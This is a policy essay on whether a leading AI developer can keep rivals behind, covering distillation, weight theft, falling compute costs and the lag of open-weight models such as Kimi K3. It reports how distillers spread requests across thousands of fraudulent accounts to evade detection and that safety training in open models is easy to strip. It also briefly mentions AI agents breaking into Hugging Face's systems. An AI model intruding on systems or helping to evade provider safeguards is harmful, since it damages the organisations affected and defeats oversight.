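A published paper spares followers many failed experiments, but they still have to get the method working and pay for their own training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, working from limited public information.

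Even if a leader stops publishing, followers can discover many methods for themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) lists 36 improvements to the main stage of training used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. For the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

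Secrecy therefore protects expensive discoveries better than cheap ones. Barnett's list may also make the follower's task look too easy, because it covers only disclosed methods, and companies have the most reason to hide those that others would struggle to find.

The leader also reads its followers' papers. Many Chinese developers publish their weights and methods, so a leader that publishes nothing still gets their ideas.

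### Staff who change employer

Employees know things that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed and which small details kept a training run stable. A competitor that hires one of these employees can have this knowledge on the employee's first day, but using it takes longer. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood all of a leader's methods would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would move further ahead.

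A leader can't easily stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. The law does forbid them to take confidential documents, but some do. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. A company can limit what employees are able to take by letting each of them see only part of the work, but this slows research.

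Staff also move to the leading companies, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Staff moves probably spread ideas quickly among the leading American companies but help a Chinese follower much less.

### The knowledge that something works

Epoch AI suggests that one company's AI breakthrough persuades others that the same approach is worth a large investment, much as other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after Roger Bannister first did it in 1954. Within months of OpenAI's o1, several companies, including DeepSeek, had released reasoning models of their own. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is 4 × 10^25.

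Knowing that something is possible removes much of the risk of trying it, even if a follower doesn't know how it was done. A leader can prevent this only by hiding the result, which means giving up the sales and the credit. Anthropic kept private the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but by publishing the proof it showed competitors what such a model could do.

### The falling cost of a given capability

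Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how spending on compute turns into a better model. If a developer spends i dollars, the performance p of its model is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance a developer can get from that many operations. Better chips raise f_h, and better algorithms raise f_a. As both rise, the cost of any fixed level of performance falls. Training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

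Older estimates for language models suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of these estimates, in which the requirement halves every 6, 7.5 and 8 months. If the requirement falls threefold a year and the price of compute stays the same, a training run that cost $1 billion would cost about $333 million a year later and about $111 million after two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, which would lower the two-year cost to about $66 million.

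More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one score, gives a sixfold fall each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The table shows what these rates would mean if the price of compute did not change.

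| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a $1 billion run two years later | Time for the cost to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimates, low end | 3 times | $111 million | 25 months |
| Epoch AI's index | 6 times | $28 million | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | $10 million | 12 months |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | $3.9 million | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | $280,000 | 7 months |

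The estimates vary so much because few companies reveal how much compute they use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and finds that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, but describes this method as quite unreliable. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, so the compute needed to reach a given test score may fall faster than the compute needed to make a model equally useful in practice. The highest estimates are therefore probably too high for general ability, though a severalfold fall each year seems likely.

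Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more when a developer uses more compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In the paper's experiments, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer in a small training run and 26 times as much in a run 30 times as large. These experiments were tiny by modern standards, so applying the result to frontier models is a bold extrapolation.

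### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $111 million, and the cost of training a model to a given level falls threefold each year. After two years, the follower can match the leader's original model. But the leader can now spend its $1 billion on a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start, so the follower is still behind by a factor of nine in compute.

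Pilz, Heim and Brown call the first result the access effect and the second the performance effect. The gap between leaders and followers can widen, because leaders have historically raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms to themselves. The gap closes on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so improving them further has little value.

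If transformative AI requires some fixed level of capability, falling costs will eventually let many followers reach it, and a leader would need something other than high costs to shut them out permanently. But the leader could still use its advantage in the years before followers reach that level, and could stay ahead of them afterward.

A leader can slow the fall in the computing power followers need by hiding its own algorithms, but it can't stop other people from finding new ones. Governments that restrict chips face the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that a training run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The American rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H200s. If the number of chips needed keeps falling threefold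 each year, 760 H200s will be able to do the work two years from now that takes about 6,800 today.

### How distillation works

The term distillation comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that another model gives to every possible answer. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for this, so competitors use a simpler method. They send the model many prompts, collect the answers and train their own model to predict those answers piece by piece.

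The reasoning that a leader's model writes before it answers is especially valuable for distillation, because a follower's model trained on it can learn how to work through a problem. OpenAI and Google hide this reasoning from customers, and distillers look for ways to extract it. A follower can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's work or to create training tasks.

Selling access to a model exposes it to distillation because customers can train another model on the answers they buy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send that prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, while distillers spread their requests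 among as many accounts as they can. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

Nathan Lambert suggests another reason companies find this hard to stop. In Interconnects, he hypothesizes that reasoning models tend so strongly to write out their reasoning that a complete fix would make them much less intelligent. Companies would then have to choose between protecting a model and selling a good one. He thinks Anthropic should say so if this is true.

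### What distillation cannot transfer

A small student model can't learn everything from a large teacher model. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Students also tend to do worse on questions that need broad factual knowledge, so a few good test scores can make a student look closer to its teacher than it is.

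A follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning, because a model must learn from its own attempts, which the follower can't buy from the leader. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writes that distilled answers can start a model off in a new field, but that a great deal of work follows. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final ability.

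A model trained by distillation can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to good internal distillation from Opus. A follower that adds its own training could in principle pass the leader, though he considers this unlikely.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

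In a memo on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said the copies did not match the full capabilities of the originals. The day before the memo, a House committee had approved a bill to identify the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

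In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, its powerful new open-weight model. He presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). In September, American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had targeted Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, according to *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026).

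Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the July accusation by writing that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

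Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds, because Fable was also on sale for three days in June, before the government's order, and Moonshot could have added Fable's answers late in K3's training. But Lambert, who knows how that late stage works, also thinks the timing means that Fable probably had no effect on K3, so the charge about Fable looks doubtful. The February charge against Moonshot is separate. It concerns earlier versions of Claude, and Anthropic supported it with much more detail.

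### How much of the followers' progress distillation explains

Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has long supported export controls, and it argues on this basis that rapid Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports government action against distillation but concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any company's development depends on distillation.

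Lambert tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's figures. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, MiniMax and Moonshot would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion tokens at the corresponding stage of its training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and did not think distillation was a crucial factor for any of these companies.

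Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, agrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026). He writes that frontier models' answers are useful, especially for getting a model to start reasoning, but "far from being the primary driver of progress" in China. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, ending distillation completely would cause only a temporary setback, mostly for independent developers, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

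Epoch AI comes closest to a numerical estimate, with a weakly held guess that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold without eliminating it. If "several-fold" means threefold, the follower would still be behind by a factor of about 3.3. Costs fall threefold in a year at the older rate, or in about six months at a rate of tenfold a year, so distillation might spare a follower six to twelve months of waiting for costs to fall. That would help substantially in a race where a few months matter, but most of the followers' progress would still have to come from their own work and other channels.

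Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic has tightened its identity checks and shares information about suspicious accounts, though Just Security notes that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such sharing between competitors. Blocking every Chinese account would not stop indirect distillation, because once one developer has trained an open-weight model partly on Claude's answers, others can learn from that model without using Claude themselves.

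### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, even if the model was never released. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could transfer that in just over six hours. A company can limit how fast data leaves its systems. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 26 days, giving the company more time to notice.

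A follower that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model, and it can't learn from the weights alone how to train the next one. But it could use the stolen model for its own research immediately. If that model was the leader's best research tool, the follower's tools would be as good as the leader's until the leader built something better.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security for AI developers. At level 3, a company can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at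 or just below level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but Anthropic had already acknowledged similar weaknesses in its August risk report. It wrote that its current protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer was secure enough against such attackers. These are judgments about vulnerability and don't show that anyone has stolen a model.

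Security that doesn't guard against insiders is also weaker against outsiders. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* argues that a company vulnerable to many of its own staff is vulnerable to many other attackers, because they can hack an employee's account. Attackers could also bribe or recruit the employee, as Soviet intelligence did with Manhattan Project scientists.

A leader could in principle prevent the theft of its model weights, but doing so would take a long time. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development, and argues that companies would probably need the government's help. Meanwhile, AI is making attacks easier. According to the FAR.AI talk, someone used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that most servers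 run on. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they have to fix nearly all of them, while a thief may need only a few.

### If the leader stops selling and publishing

If a leader sold no access to its new model, followers couldn't distill it directly. They would still have the answers they had already collected from older models, and they could use open-weight models as teachers, as American companies already do. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. Lambert notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher anyway.

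If the leader also stopped publishing, followers could still read everyone else's papers and hire the leader's staff. They would also learn what was possible whenever the leader used its model for something visible, such as a new drug or a mathematical proof. To hide this, the leader would have to give up most of the model's benefits.

Training would continue to get cheaper, though more slowly if many new algorithms had come from the leader. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.3-fold, the cost of a given capability falls tenfold in about 20 months. If followers took two years instead of one to make a threefold algorithmic gain, the same fall would take about 34 months, so the leader's secrecy would delay a follower with a tenth of its compute by a little over a year. With no new algorithms, the fall would take almost nine years, but Barnett's results make that very unlikely.

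If leaders stopped selling access to their models, followers could still try to steal them and would have more reason to do so. If level 5 security is five years away, a leader that stopped selling its best model today could keep it from customers immediately, but could not be confident of keeping it from a foreign intelligence service until about 2031.

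## Open-weight models and the measured gap

Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that are only some months behind the best ones American companies sell, so nobody has to steal these models.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can copy the weights, share them and run the model on private computers, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also remove safeguards. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse.

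No government could take an open-weight model off the market as abruptly as the Commerce Department did with its letter on Fable 5 in June 2026. A government could forbid domestic companies to use the model, or stop the developer from publishing the next one, but existing copies would keep working.

Open-weight models are the strongest objection to the idea that an early leader could shut out followers. Each open release gives everyone with enough chips a level of AI that no leader can take back. But this applies only to capabilities that open models already have. If open models are four months behind, a leader can keep a new capability to itself for about four months, while a lag of several years would give it time to do a great deal.

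### Measuring the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from five fields. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
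| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| CAISI's overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

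To get the overall score, CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds on any task are about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 per cent chance.

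In the last step, CAISI converted the gap from points into time. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's estimate differs mostly because it used different tests. The best models now get nearly everything right in competition mathematics, so those tests can't show much of a gap. V4 Pro did much worse on the hacking challenges and the two non-public tests. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so it is unlikely to have set the model up badly.

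### Other estimates

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. It found GLM-5.2 about as good overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one for hacking and one for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figures, using an index of AI progress from Artificial Analysis.

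| Source and date | Open models | What they did | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | the best at each date since January 2023 | many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | the best at each date since January 2026 | many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine benchmarks, two not public | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general tests | 6 months |
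| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | several | furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | many benchmarks combined | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### Why the estimates differ

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers trained on those questions or very similar ones. Some testers also run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep private questions secret. This can make a model perform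 slightly worse, which could explain part of the difference.

VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis also found a wider gap after it began keeping many of its test questions secret in the autumn. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under the old system and 12 points behind under the new one, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Even Lambert, who builds open models, said the old ranking had rated them too highly.

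The estimates also depend on which models count as equal. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). The gap is eight months if Kimi K2.6 counts as equal to GPT-5, and five months if it counts as equal to Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI uses a lenient version of the second method. It resamples the test results many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six.

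The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points is roughly seven months of progress, close to CAISI's figure. Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch AI and CAISI therefore seems to come from their different rules for calling two models equal.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured, and is shortest on the day a leading open model comes out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by Raschka's measure it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If open developers released a model every 90 days that matched a 64-day-old closed model, the lag would rise from 64 days to 154 before each new release, and would average 109.

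On this evidence, the best open-weight models usually seem to be four to eight months behind the best closed models on sale, and less on the day a strong open-weight model is released.

### Whether the lag is changing

Epoch AI's figure for the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is at the top of the newer range.

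Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic about open models. It uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It estimates that closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, which puts open models 4.4 months behind. But the task length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, though that seems unlikely. Mozilla is a long-standing advocate of open software, and the results at Artificial Analysis suggest that some of the recent catching up happened only on the tests.

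This evidence suggests that the time lag between leaders and followers is not steadily increasing, even though AI does a growing share of the leaders' research. This weakens the premise that a lead grows by itself, at least for models the public can use. If progress accelerated, however, the same time lag could mean a larger gap in capability.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). In a broader ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40 per cent less. Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

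Moonshot's own figures were more modest than that headline. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on only 12. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, before Artificial Analysis made more of its questions secret. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models.

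Raschka estimates that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. It was a strong release that kept China about as close as before but did not eliminate the gap.

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability before its weights were public for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, K3 32.2 and GLM-5.2 24.4, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the target computer. The American models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

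The second test was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test shows only that K3 can sometimes take over a small, poorly protected network once it is inside.

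The difference of 44 percentage points is a poor measure of how far K3 lags in time. In tests that CAISI published earlier that month, GPT-5.5, from April, scored about 41 per cent on ExploitBench. The two sets of tests are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between them. But the results suggest that K3 had not reached the level of April's best models, and that much of the gap came from very fast American progress since then.

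The Decoder offers another explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, which would have taught it little about hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block answers on that subject. If so, a leader can sell a model and still keep one of its abilities from followers. This is plausible, but not every Chinese model is especially weak at hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

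The comparison also overstates the American lead for someone choosing among public models. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

Open models can be dangerous even if they lag six months behind the leading ones. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 took security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

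### What the lag leaves out

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger unreleased models, so the leaders' true lead was probably longer. Followers also have unreleased models, but a company that needs attention and customers has less reason to delay a release.

The estimates also leave out the compute needed to run a model. Anyone may download K3, but few people could run it at home, because all of its 2.8 trillion weights have to be in memory. It uses only about 50 billion of them for each token it processes, which reduces calculation but not the memory needed. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation, the weights are stored mainly in a four-bit format, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory on those chips. NVIDIA's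 *Kimi K3* lists the newer Blackwell generation as the supported hardware.

Moonshot itself didn't have enough chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

A lead in compute matters most if AI's power comes from running a huge number of copies at once. If a leader and a follower have the same model but the leader has seven times as much compute, the leader can run seven times as many copies working as researchers or programmers.

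Open models are often cheap to run, which offsets part of this disadvantage. UK AISI used advertised prices to compare the cost of running pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. The difference was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12.

Evidence on how much people use open models is mixed. OpenRouter is a service that connects programmers to many models. Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, estimated that one rack of Nvidia servers, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on 27 October, according to VnExpress. But OpenRouter is only part of the market. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing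 more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI had processed for software developers at the end of March.

Cloutier and colleagues also argue that the usefulness of open-weight models has grown more than the lag suggests. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. If a model is good enough for a job, the customer may not care that a better one exists.

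### The dispute over restrictions

K3 intensified the debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already warning policymakers about powerful open models. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI after criticising Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 in June, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". He also called such models "inherently decelerationist" in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*.

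If customers can get nearly the same ability from open-weight models for much less money, the leading companies could well earn less and have less to spend on the next generation. That is a reason for OpenAI's investors to worry, but a government would need a further reason to protect the companies' profits, such as a belief that the country's safety depends on their staying ahead.

The security argument against open weights is stronger. UK AISI considers it a permanent risk to release weights that are dangerous in the wrong hands, and sees open models' lag as time for defenders to prepare. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, supporters of openness reply that the same models protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, and its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems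 that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a criminal gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

Both sides have a point, but neither settles whether an American ban would help. A ban could protect the sales of closed models, but attackers would keep their copies and Chinese developers could still build on one another's work. It would also have taken a useful tool away from Hugging Face. A ban would be much less effective than chip restrictions at shutting out foreign followers.

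Mozilla wrote in September that the US government had debated and rejected a ban on open-weight models within the previous six weeks. In August, the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models' hacking abilities reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web.

### Who pays, and whether releases would continue

Publishing a model's weights makes the most sense for a company that can't serve everyone who wants the model. Krywko explains that open weights let other companies run Moonshot's K3 on their own chips, which spreads the model far beyond Moonshot's own service. The attention this brings also helps to raise money. Mowshowitz relays a report that, after K3's success, Moonshot told investors it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months.

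Investors pay for much of this work because sales are still small. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and the stock market valued it at $65 billion by July 2026, more than 600 times as much. A $1 billion training run would take nearly ten years of revenue at the 2025 level. Shareholders who pay that price expect large profits later, which are hard to earn from a model that any competitor may host.

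Some American companies have a different reason to fund open-weight models. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 23 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia is spending $6 billion to train Nemotron 4 as an American answer to Chinese open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever more people run models, whoever made them. Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, gains in a similar way because it rents out computers. Both companies can afford to give models away for a long time, though Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic and may not want to undercut it too much. Raschka puts Ergo 175 days behind at release, so the best American open model was nearly three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

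Companies have often kept their best models closed while publishing the weights of others. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher and stayed closed. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max but gives away other Qwen models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. But Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

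Companies would have less reason to publish their weights as models approached transformative AI. A follower gives away its weights partly because it isn't winning. If Moonshot took the lead, it could charge high prices for a closed model, and publishing the weights would give its best research tool to American companies with far more chips to run it on. The Chinese government might also forbid the release of a model with obvious military uses, and the American government might do the same to Nvidia or Amazon. Open-weight releases could therefore stop just when the argument about early leaders matters most.

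A single capable developer could keep followers from being shut out by continuing to release open-weight models, and the developer furthest behind would have the most to gain from doing so. But if every developer stopped, the open models already released would quickly fall behind. The best closed models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a gap of 8 points would grow to 22 within a year. That is roughly the gap between the original GPT-4, from March 2023, and o3, which OpenAI released two years later.

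## Whether competition between companies keeps access open

Even if everyone stopped publishing weights, customers could still use the best models as long as one leading company kept selling them. Competition is the usual reason to expect that one would. If several companies have models of about the same quality, a company that withholds its model loses customers to one that sells, and so loses money for its next training run. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for compute, which makes better AI. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

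### When selling beats withholding

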